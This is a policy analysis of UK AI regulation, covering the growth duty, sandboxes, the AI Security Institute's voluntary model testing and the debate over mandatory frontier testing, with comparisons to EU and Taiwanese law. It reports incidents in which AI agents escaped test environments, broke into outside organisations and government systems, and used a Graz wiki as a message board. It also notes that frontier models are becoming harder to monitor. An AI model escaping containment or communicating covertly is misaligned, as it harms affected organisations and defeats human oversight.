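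Ministers would also gain a statutory power to tell each regulator, through "strategic steers", what growth means in its field. Something similar already happens without the bill. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) describes "Growth Goals" agreed with regulators. Under these, Ofgem will speed up electricity connections for projects such as data centres, and the Environment Agency will simplify the rules on their backup power. The Health and Safety Executive will publish guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI and robots, which should help workers as well as manufacturers. Ministers have also started reviewing the main regulators' performance and plan to do so twice a year.

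The third part of the bill would let the government relax or suspend existing laws for a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. The government has not published a list of safety rules that would be exempt from this power. The briefing notes promise safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. In March, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that a sandbox could never modify. According to Hansard, Lloyd promised "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety" but did not say that any particular rule would be exempt.

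A complete ban on changing safety rules would prevent some of the trials the government wants. British shipping law, for instance, assumes that a ship has a captain and sailors on board, so a trial of crewless ships has to replace that rule with another way of preventing collisions. Parliament could still forbid any change to some protections, such as an injured person's right to compensation or the regulator's power to stop a trial.

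### The AI Growth Lab

The AI Growth Lab currently exists only in an advisory form. The government launched it on 8 June 2026, starting with legal services, according to its announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. Companies can discuss their products with four bodies together: the regulators for solicitors and licensed conveyancers, the Legal Services Board and the ICO. For example, a firm might ask whether its software can process a client's confidential letters. David Lammy, then the justice secretary, presented the lab as a way to drive growth in a sector that contributes over £40 billion a year, according to the UK government's *Legal innovation to be supercharged by new AI growth project*.

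The first group has about 10 to 12 participants and runs for up to nine months, according to MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026). Applications closed on 27 September, and work was due to begin in early November. Under the terms in the UK government's *AI Growth Lab*, participants get no money, approval or "safe harbour" (a promise that regulators will not act against them), and all the usual rules still apply.

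Companies therefore have a fairly weak reason to join. The law firm Howard Kennedy notes that taking part could slow down a product in a competitive market and that participants receive no certificate. It thinks the guidance may still be worth the trouble, because AI creates risks that lawyers have not faced before. In one 2026 case, a tribunal held that putting confidential material into an open AI tool makes the material public, so the client loses legal privilege. Howard Kennedy also expects that companies which join early may influence how regulators interpret the rules. This is useful if the companies bring practical knowledge, but their clients will not take part in those discussions.

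A statutory lab could change the rules themselves and would cover many sectors. The government plans to start with uses of AI that fit its industrial strategy.

### One product in a statutory sandbox

A start-up might build software that can do all the legal work of buying a flat. In England and Wales, only solicitors, licensed conveyancers and certain other authorised people may prepare the transfer document for a fee. The advisory lab could explain how a conveyancer might use the software, but it could not let the software replace the conveyancer.

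Under the process in the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), officials would first identify this rule as the barrier, and the government would then legislate for a sandbox. Businesses could apply only after that. The start-up would therefore have to persuade the government to create a sandbox and then apply for a place, possibly alongside its competitors.

If admitted, the company would agree the scope and safeguards with the authorities. They might allow 500 purchases in a year, provided that every buyer consents, insurance covers any mistake and a conveyancer is available to take over. During the trial, they could monitor complaints, financial losses and the share of documents that the Land Registry sends back. Under the guidance, the authorities could pause or stop a test "if risks emerge", but it gives no threshold. They should set one in advance, such as two buyers losing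 money because of the software. Otherwise officials would have to choose it during the trial, when the company's investors are hoping for good results and a minister may already have praised the project.

After a successful trial, the government could lay legislation to make the change permanent, and other companies could then sell similar products. But 500 purchases without a serious mistake would not prove that serious mistakes are very rare. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, comes from

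(1 − rate)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a rate of about 0.6 per cent. If 100,000 buyers a year then used the software, as many as 600 of them could have a serious problem. Human conveyancers make mistakes too, so this would not necessarily be a reason to keep the old rule. It would be a reason to keep monitoring the product after the trial ends.

The step from trial to permanent law is also the most controversial. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) says it may be "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", meaning powers that let ministers change acts of parliament through secondary legislation. Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a broader bill on regulators, hopes it is such a power, because parliament has too little time to update old laws. For example, private e-scooters remain illegal on public roads years after the transport department proposed a bill. Using secondary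 legislation is faster but weakens scrutiny, since parliament can normally only accept or reject it, not amend it.

A sandbox can also help a regulator improve its safety checks. In November 2026 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced one that will study how to evaluate safety measures in digital mental health products (*AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026).

### A profitable product that may badly harm a few people

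Mental health is a good test of what a growth duty would do. Suppose an AI therapy app has 200,000 users and earns £20 million a year. Doctors have reported cases suggesting that it makes a crisis much worse for one user in 10,000, or 20 people a year. The regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the app is the cause, so the expected number of serious harms is six a year. A proper study would take a year.

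| Option during the study | Expected serious harms | Loss to the economy | Total cost at £1 million per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the app on sale | 6 | None | £6 million |
| Exclude high-risk users and add human checks | 2 | £2 million | £4 million |
| Suspend the app | 0 | £5 million | £5 million |

These numbers are invented. The loss from a suspension is smaller than the company's sales because many users would spend the money on another app or something else.

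Under the present duty, growth is one factor to consider. The regulator would have to consider the loss and whether a milder measure would be enough, so it would probably choose the restrictions. If they were unworkable, it could suspend the app to protect patients. Even a 10 per cent chance that the app was the cause could justify suspension, as long as the regulator had considered growth and its decision was reasonable.

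If growth were an objective equal to safety, the regulator would have to trade one off against the other. An MP introduced a bill to give regulators a growth objective in March 2025, but it never got past its first reading, according to Parallel Parliament's *Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill 2024-26* (2025). Without workable restrictions, on the figures above, suspending the app would be better by £1 million. But the app would stay on sale if the chance that it is the cause were 20 per cent, which would reduce the expected harm to £4 million, or if the company persuaded officials to count its whole £20 million of revenue as the economic loss. Nobody knows the probability or the economic loss well, and the company could afford to hire experts to dispute both.

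A ministerial priority could influence the regulator less openly. If a minister issued a steer to help digital health companies grow, the regulator would still make the decision, but a suspension would look bad at its next performance review, while waiting for the study would look careful. If the app turned out to be dangerous, 20 people would have suffered in the meantime. Much would depend on who is minister, because a steer could instead emphasise that growth depends on public trust, which would make a suspension easier to defend.

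With these numbers, the restrictions are the best choice if a pound of economic loss has between two-thirds and twice the weight of a pound of harm. If it has less, suspension is best, and if it has more, the app should stay on sale. The legal weight matters even more when no cheap safeguard exists and the evidence is thin, as is common with new AI products. The calculation also leaves out the people the app helps, some of whom might otherwise wait months for a therapist.

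### Slow regulators and lenient ones

The government's best argument concerns the patients harmed by delay. According to its briefing notes, nearly 750,000 patients' scans went unreported for more than four weeks over the past year, and every four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10 per cent. If AI can read some scans safely, needlessly delaying its approval will lead to deaths, even though nobody will be able to identify which patients died as a result. However, the government attributes the backlog to a shortage of radiologists, and its notes do not show how much of the backlog faster regulation would remove.

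The economic evidence is more mixed. Only about one in five businesses say that regulators support innovation or understand their business well enough to give tailored advice. Nearly a third of the heads of British AI start-ups are considering a move abroad, but they cite a lack of capital as well as complex regulation. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) argue that governments regulate too much because the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services rather than on departments' own budgets. They cite survey figures in which the smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. This is a strong case for simpler forms and free advice, but a much weaker one for leaving a product on sale when it may be hurting people.

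Critics worry most about regulators' independence. Malcolm Dowden, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*, expects ministers' power to steer regulators to be especially controversial in the House of Lords. Peers had already raised similar concerns about a 2025 data law that made innovation and growth part of the ICO's remit. Dowden also recalls that the government's AI action plan suggested an overly cautious regulator might lose some of its functions to a body more willing to take risks. Officials who remember that suggestion may hesitate to suspend a popular product, even if no minister contacts them about it.

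Ministers want regulators to take more risks, but the National Audit Office complains that the Treasury and the business department have not asked other departments to state how much risk they would accept. Looser mortgage rules, for example, would help more people buy homes but would also lead to more repossessions. If ministers do not say how many repossessions they would tolerate, the regulator will have to guess and will probably get the blame. In June 2026 a committee of MPs also found that the two departments lacked a "robust plan" for cutting the costs of regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

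Carr doubts that a stronger duty would change many decisions. When officials tried to count the duties of Natural England, the conservation regulator, they gave up at 400. Former heads of the water and energy regulators told Carr they had so many duties that they could justify almost anything. This makes the critics' fear of the duty itself look exaggerated, but it also means a regulator that wanted to be lenient could easily find a legal reason.

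The steers threaten regulators' independence more than the duty does, because a regulator can decide for itself how to weigh a duty but has to answer to the minister who wrote the steer. The bill could reduce this threat by banning steers about individual products and requiring ministers to publish every steer.

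## Voluntary model testing and the fear of losing access: the UK AI Security Institute

British regulators deal with AI products in hospitals, law firms and warehouses, but none is responsible for the frontier models that many of those products run on. UK AISI tests those models by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator, so the growth duty does not apply to it. Officials fear that a new law would make developers less willing to cooperate.

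### From a promised law to none

In July 2024 a newly elected Labour government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. A year later, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) still described the British approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the American one. The legislation was repeatedly delayed. By November 2025 people expected it in mid-2026, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025), but there was still no bill in December 2026.

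The government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or free speech. This narrowed the institute's focus but did not reduce its legal powers, because it had none.

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents from American companies attacked government websites in several countries. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, resisted, telling an audience at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

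The prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded more alarmed. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" he wants countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

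Burnham hopes to put these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The third guardrail comes close to what supporters of mandatory testing want, but Burnham is seeking agreement on it from other governments before he asks parliament for it. He has kept the option of acting at home before the negotiations end, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

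### How the institute tests models

A developer that cooperates gives UK AISI access to a model, often before the public can use it. The institute's specialists then test how people could misuse the model. They might ask it to break into a practice network, or try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. If they find a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix it before launch. The specialists can also keep testing after release, when people have had time to find new uses for the model.

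UK AISI cannot demand a model or stop a release, and the developer decides what to do with the test results. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, said in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or any action when the state and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap is the most serious, because the state's own test would change the outcome only when they disagree.

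Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, contrasted the institute's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, Business Quarter reports. The comparison is a little unfair because much of the £2 trillion pays for chips, buildings and electricity, but it does suggest that far more people work on making models than on checking them for the British public. The latest Budget added £500 million for purposes including frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the government's announcement does not break down the sum.

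The institute reported that two OpenAI tools had passed its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Once the best models can pass a test that quickly, it no longer shows how much better the next models are, so the institute has to keep building harder tests.

Ministers have used UK AISI's work mainly as a warning. The institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and he asked it to publish the letter on the day he spoke to MPs. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and raised the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but they are free to decline.

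### The argument from access

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained on 6 December why the government would not go further. His interviewer on the BBC asked about a law to slow frontier AI and then about compulsory independent testing, and Reynolds gave much the same answer to both. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Companies abroad develop the leading models.
2. A British legal duty might lead those companies to withhold their models from Britain.
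3. Losing the models would damage the economy and leave the state knowing less about the risks.
4. Britain should therefore not legislate alone.

*UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026), the longest account of Reynolds's remarks, quotes him as saying that people want "emotionally satisfying" steps. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). Few of his opponents claim that a law would make the risks disappear, and a law can be worth having even if it doesn't, as drink-driving laws are.

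Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials fear a new regulator could lead to UK AISI losing its early access to American tools. The fear is understandable, because companies may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them. Once a finding can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will want to read everything before the engineers send it.

### Foreign developers and British law

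Reynolds is largely right that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models, and Byrne's committee agrees. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

A country can regulate what an industry sells there without hosting the industry. A Swiss drug company has to satisfy the British medicines regulator before it can sell a pill in Britain, and Korea's AI Basic Act already applies to foreign developers. When a British bank pays for access to an American model, Parliament can attach conditions to the sale.

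Narayan argued at the party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. Training on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit by the owner, and a developer can still buy licences. Copyright law also did little to restrain a model trained elsewhere in the closest case so far. The picture agency Getty dropped its claim about the training of an image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A frontier law that applied only to development in Britain would have the same weakness, which a law that applied to sales would avoid.

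Neither kind would do much about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Byrne's committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models, and that they are hard to control once released. Without a sale, there is no customer relationship to regulate, and a developer with nothing to lose in Britain could ignore a request for early testing. Metreweli wants independent testing to cover these models too. Testing before release matters most for them because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

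### Whether legal duties keep models away

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the research group GovAI, provides good evidence on how often developers have held models back. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares the US date of each release with the EU and UK dates and gives the most likely reason for any gap, judged from public sources.

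| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the model then ranked best | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The study counts 68 delays and non-releases, apparently treating the EU and the UK separately, and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Reynolds's fear therefore has some basis. Smith (2026) uses the same 7 per cent in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* to argue that regulatory friction already delays British access. Smith does not mention that Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model, the kind Reynolds fears losing. Public sources may also exaggerate the role of regulation, because a company that isn't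 ready to launch has reason to blame the regulator.

Data protection laws caused most of the delays, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Developers cannot easily remove personal data from a finished model, so they may have to choose between a long argument with the regulator and staying out of the market. Giving testers access to the finished model for two weeks is much easier, and the larger developers already do it.

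Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The study attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower answers about how the rules applied to language models. If that is right, how a British testing duty worked would matter as much as whether it existed. A duty with a fixed time limit and a published method would probably drive away fewer models than a vague one.

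There is little data on the effects of laws about AI itself. The study finds no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act delayed or prevented any release. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. Developers may behave differently now that a breach can be expensive.

Korea and California are poor tests for other reasons. Few companies would give up the Korean market over a duty that lets them send documents after releasing a model and carries little risk of a fine. Several of the leading developers are based in California and can hardly withhold their models from their own staff and neighbours, so their compliance there would not show what they would do in Britain.

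A rough calculation suggests when withholding would make sense. Suppose a developer earns £1 billion a year in Britain and launches four models a year, each of which would raise its British sales by a fifth. A compulsory test holds up each launch by two weeks, or eight weeks a year in all:

£1 billion × 0.2 × 8/52 ≈ £31 million

Leaving Britain would cost the developer the whole £1 billion, so it would stay. It might launch in America first, which would leave British customers one model behind for eight weeks a year. If it was going to give UK AISI access to the model anyway, the extra delay could be close to zero.

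These figures are made up, and they leave out the possible loss of sales abroad, which a developer would probably mind most. If British officials could stop a release, their reasons might persuade other governments to stop it too. A developer that could lose sales worldwide over one bad result might prefer not to submit the model at all. The fear that developers will withhold models is therefore a much stronger argument against a power to block releases, or a law to slow development, than against a duty to allow a test. Reynolds treated the slowdown and the test as equally risky.

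### What Britain would lose

British organisations mostly rent their AI through subscriptions and cloud services, so a withdrawal would affect many industries at once. Byrne's committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output a year. If every new model reached Britain 71 days late, and all of that gain depended on having the newest model, output would be up to £7 billion a year lower (£38 billion × 71/365). The actual loss would be far smaller, since most firms would keep using the previous model with little disruption. A permanent withdrawal of all the leading models would be more serious, but the GovAI study contains no such case.

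Delay would do more harm in cybersecurity. In two pilot programmes, the government used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code belonging to 18 departments, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. If a developer withholds a model from Britain, an attacker abroad can still use it to break into a British hospital. The hospital could not use the model to defend itself, and UK AISI might not have studied it.

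This supports Reynolds's caution, though it applies more to total withdrawal than to a short test. The developer could also give the institute and selected defenders access during the test, before ordinary customers get it. Anthropic did something similar with its Mythos model, which it withheld from general release and offered to organisations that could use it for defence. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, sees this as a possible template for responsible disclosure.

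The officials' fear that a legal duty would make companies less candid is harder to assess, because nobody outside the institute can see what companies volunteer. A duty would probably secure the minimum from every developer that sells in Britain, but it might reduce the informal help that the most cooperative ones give now. That trade would be worth making if even one important developer stopped cooperating, since the institute could do nothing about it today, but not if all of them went on cooperating for years. Parliament could also leave the testing with UK AISI and give the power to punish to a separate body, as in British aviation, where accident investigators are separate from the regulator.

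### Mythos and the loss of access without a British law

Britain had no frontier AI law in June 2026, when American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and the version of Mythos it offered to trusted organisations. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

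The episode weakens the idea that Britain can keep its access by not legislating, because a British minister cannot prevent an American export control by promising light regulation. Narayan's statement to parliament in October shows that the government knows this. The government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government "to retain access" for UK AISI to the most powerful models before release. UK AISI was then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it had kept access in at least that case, but only after the government negotiated with Washington as well as the developers.

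A British testing law could still lead Britain to lose access to a model if a company objected to the rules. It could also make an American decision to withhold a model more likely, if it annoyed an administration that was deciding which allies should get one. A statutory right to test would not have helped in June, because American law forbade Anthropic to export the model, so the company could not have obeyed a British order to hand it over.

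Reynolds's longer-term answer is "sovereign capability", meaning a domestic AI industry that makes Britain less dependent on foreign models. This would help with both kinds of loss. But Narayan had said two months earlier that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law obstructs frontier training. Without solving those problems, British firms could still build useful products, safety tools or specialised models, but they could not replace Mythos, and defending public services may depend on models of that kind.

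### Acting with others

Even if all of Reynolds's premises were true, they would count only against Britain acting alone. *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that Byrne instead wants to coordinate with the EU and other mid-sized powers on conditions for market access. He argues that parliament has leverage over foreign companies because it can set such conditions for the British market. A developer might skip Britain to avoid a test, but it would be much less willing to skip Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan together. If they all accepted one another's results, the developer would also need only one test.

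Such agreement takes time, and the EU already has its own rules, which British officials do not want to copy. Parliament could pass the law now and bring the duty into force only once a set number of other countries had adopted a similar one. This would avoid most of the risk that worries Reynolds and give British negotiators something firmer to offer at the G20 than a statement of principle.

Byrne's committee also makes the familiar argument that safety rules help adoption by building trust. It adds that recent incidents, in which agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems, have damaged that trust. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, of compulsory incident reports and of any power to halt a deployment. It also suggests a general duty on developers to prevent harm. As in Japan, the link between trust and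 adoption is unproven, but the case for access to models doesn't depend on it, because the state needs to know what a model can do whether or not that knowledge encourages adoption.

Like Byrne's committee, Parliament's joint committee on human rights favours legislation. In September it had asked for a single independent AI body established by law.

Metreweli's intervention was awkward for the government because she runs one of its intelligence services. Speaking at the Doha Forum the day before Reynolds's interview, she called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with the compulsory safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Constantin reports that she wanted testing to become the norm, while Business Quarter reports that she wanted it to become an established requirement. A norm could rest on voluntary agreements,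 so her speech does not necessarily contradict Reynolds, but it suggests that the security services consider the present arrangements inadequate.

For now, the government prefers voluntary promises. In early December King Charles unveiled principles for developing and using frontier AI responsibly, which Google, Nvidia and OpenAI had agreed to.

### The powers that ministers do want

On 19 October the government did propose some AI legislation, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would consult industry and set the details through secondary legislation. A week earlier Narayan had mentioned possible measures,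 including reporting near misses and reducing the risks that AI creates across several organisations at once.

Smith reads the new clause much more broadly. The developer of a model could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based, if an energy company or a data centre relied on the model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run tests of its own and penalise it for refusing. Smith objects that the government introduced these powers so late that parliament had very little time to examine them.

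Smith is a critic of the clause, and the detailed rules may turn out narrower. But if this reading is correct, the government has asked for a form of compulsory testing while its business secretary argues that compulsory testing could deprive Britain of the best models. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because the clause would cover a model when an essential service uses it, whereas the duty Reynolds rejects would cover every frontier model before release. Still, a developer could avoid British testing under the clause by refusing to supply British power companies, which are among the customers that most need good tools against hackers. The government's own proposal therefore also risks losing access to models, and ministers evidently think that risk is worth taking.

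In September, ministers were exploring further powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Such powers would let the British state itself keep a model from British users. To use them well, ministers would need to know what the model could do, preferably before it went on sale.

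## How the European Union, Taiwan, Vietnam, California and Australia combine or separate the two aims

The European Commission gained powers over frontier models in August 2026, under a law that offers the AI industry very little support. British ministers are still debating such powers. Taiwan and Vietnam each passed a law in December 2025 that covers both promotion and safety. California added a plan for public computing to a safety statute. Australia is preparing safety duties after an AI agent broke into a government website.

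| Question | European Union: AI Act | Taiwan: AI Basic Act | Vietnam: AI Law | California: SB 53 | Australia: November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Trustworthy AI, protection of health, safety and rights, innovation | A smart nation, a stronger AI industry, safe use, rights | AI development alongside control of its risks | Openness about catastrophic risks; wider access to computing | Safety duties within standards that also cover economic opportunity |
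| Whom it binds | Companies that develop, supply or use AI | Mostly the government | Companies that develop, supply or use AI | Frontier developers, above all those with revenue over $500 million | Frontier AI companies that do business in Australia |
| Trigger | A model's capabilities, presumed from training compute; listed uses | Later classification by ministries | The risk level of a system | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Undecided |
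| How binding | Binding | Mostly principles | Binding, with extra time for existing systems | Binding | Not binding until parliament passes a law |
| Sanction | Fines; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | None in the Act | Fines, in amounts left to the government; suspension | Civil penalties | "Significant penalties", with no amount yet |
| Enforcer | The Commission for general-purpose models; mainly national authorities for other uses | No single enforcer | Ministry of Science and Technology | State attorney general | A new regulator |

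### The European Union's frontier duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mainly a safety law. Article 1 includes support for innovation among its aims, and the Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, but it gives companies no grants or computing time. The EU promotes the industry through separate programmes. In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU has also had a special envoy for industrial AI since June 2026, and a blueprint for an industrial AI strategy is forthcoming.

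Article 55 requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also track serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from hackers.

A model comes under Article 55 because of its capabilities. Training compute above 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption, which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is just as capable, which Korea's ministry cannot do.

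A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to these duties. For example, developers that sign it commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the duties.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year, so the EU in effect had a grace period too. Unlike Korea's, the EU's grace period had an end date written into the Act, so the Commission could not extend it on its own.

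According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can now demand documents (Article 91) and test a model or have it tested (Article 92). It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). Before giving such an order, it normally talks to the developer, which may offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. Article 101 allows fines for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A developer therefore has a financial reason to answer the Commission's first request truthfully, which a frontier developer in Korea probably lacks.

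### The Commission's first four months

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, Cornelißen reports, mainly ones not yet in informal contact with the office. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes officials' approach before August as very cooperative.

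OpenAI and Anthropic were in informal contact with the AI Office. Over the summer, both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside organisations. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's model attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

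In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January. Four months is quick for an EU enforcement case, since the Commission's competition cases often take years, but it is slow for frontier AI because a developer may replace the model in question before officials finish reviewing it.

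The duty to report incidents has produced at least one report. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents using a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it in public. Without knowing when the report was filed, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the duty.

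Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the summer's escapes, because the break-ins happened during tests and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act's wording partly supports each side. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything inside the laboratory were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase probably means planned trials rather than an agent that escapes by accident. Much may depend on the model involved, because the company has a weak claim to the exemption if it already sold that model in Europe but a good one if the model was unreleased.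 The most dangerous tests often involve unreleased models.

The Commission also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The British institute has about 200. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for instance about how much compute a company used. Their complaint is reasonable, since officials can only estimate that amount without access to the company's records.

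### What the digital omnibus postponed

Industrial pressure has delayed a different part of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk AI, which roughly corresponds to Korea's high-impact class. The delay came in a law that resulted from the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU rules for business.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
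|---|---|---|
| Frontier duties (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as loan assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks for generative AI already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
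| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

高雅 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the omnibus gave stand-alone systems another sixteen months and regulated products another year. The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect by adding a ban on sexual images, which the Grok scandal had made urgent.

For a bank that screens loan applicants with AI, the delay moves the start of its main duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Its duty to assess how the system affects applicants' fundamental rights also begins then. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

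The Commission's main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready, so companies could not be sure how to comply. Korean employers make the same argument about their ministry's overdue notices. National governments were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for market surveillance. Companies should not have to guess at unfinished standards, but people whom the software rejects in 2027 will have fewer rights than they would have had under the original Act.

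The EU amended its separate safety law for the sake of competitiveness, which suggests that separation does not protect a safety law from industrial policy. Separation did make the change easier to see, because the European Parliament and the member states had to vote on it, whereas in Korea the minister could announce that he would not investigate.

### Taiwan's Basic Act

Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the Act took effect on 14 January 2026. Article 1 lists many aims, including a smart nation, a stronger AI industry, international competitiveness, a safe environment for using AI and the protection of rights. Like the first article of Korea's law, it does not rank them.

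Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, which also funds research, is the lead agency for the Act. A committee under the premier sets national AI strategy. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must develop a risk classification framework that matches international practice, and the ministries for health, finance and other fields can then write rules for their own sectors. The Act's support provisions cover research, data, computing, training and trials of new products.

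Most of the safety provisions apply to the government. It has to follow seven principles, including transparency, accountability and human autonomy, and avoid uses of AI that would break the law or harm people. The Act also calls for warnings on products that the authorities identify as high-risk and for rules on liability and compensation, but it contains no fines.

A Taiwanese hospital that buys diagnostic software relies mainly on the existing medical device law for protection. The AI Basic Act may add to this once the health ministry has applied the risk framework, but the supplier can't tell from the Act alone what extra duties it will have. The government has until January 2028, two years after the Act took effect, to review other laws and bring them into line. It can fund research in the meantime, so the timetable favours promotion.

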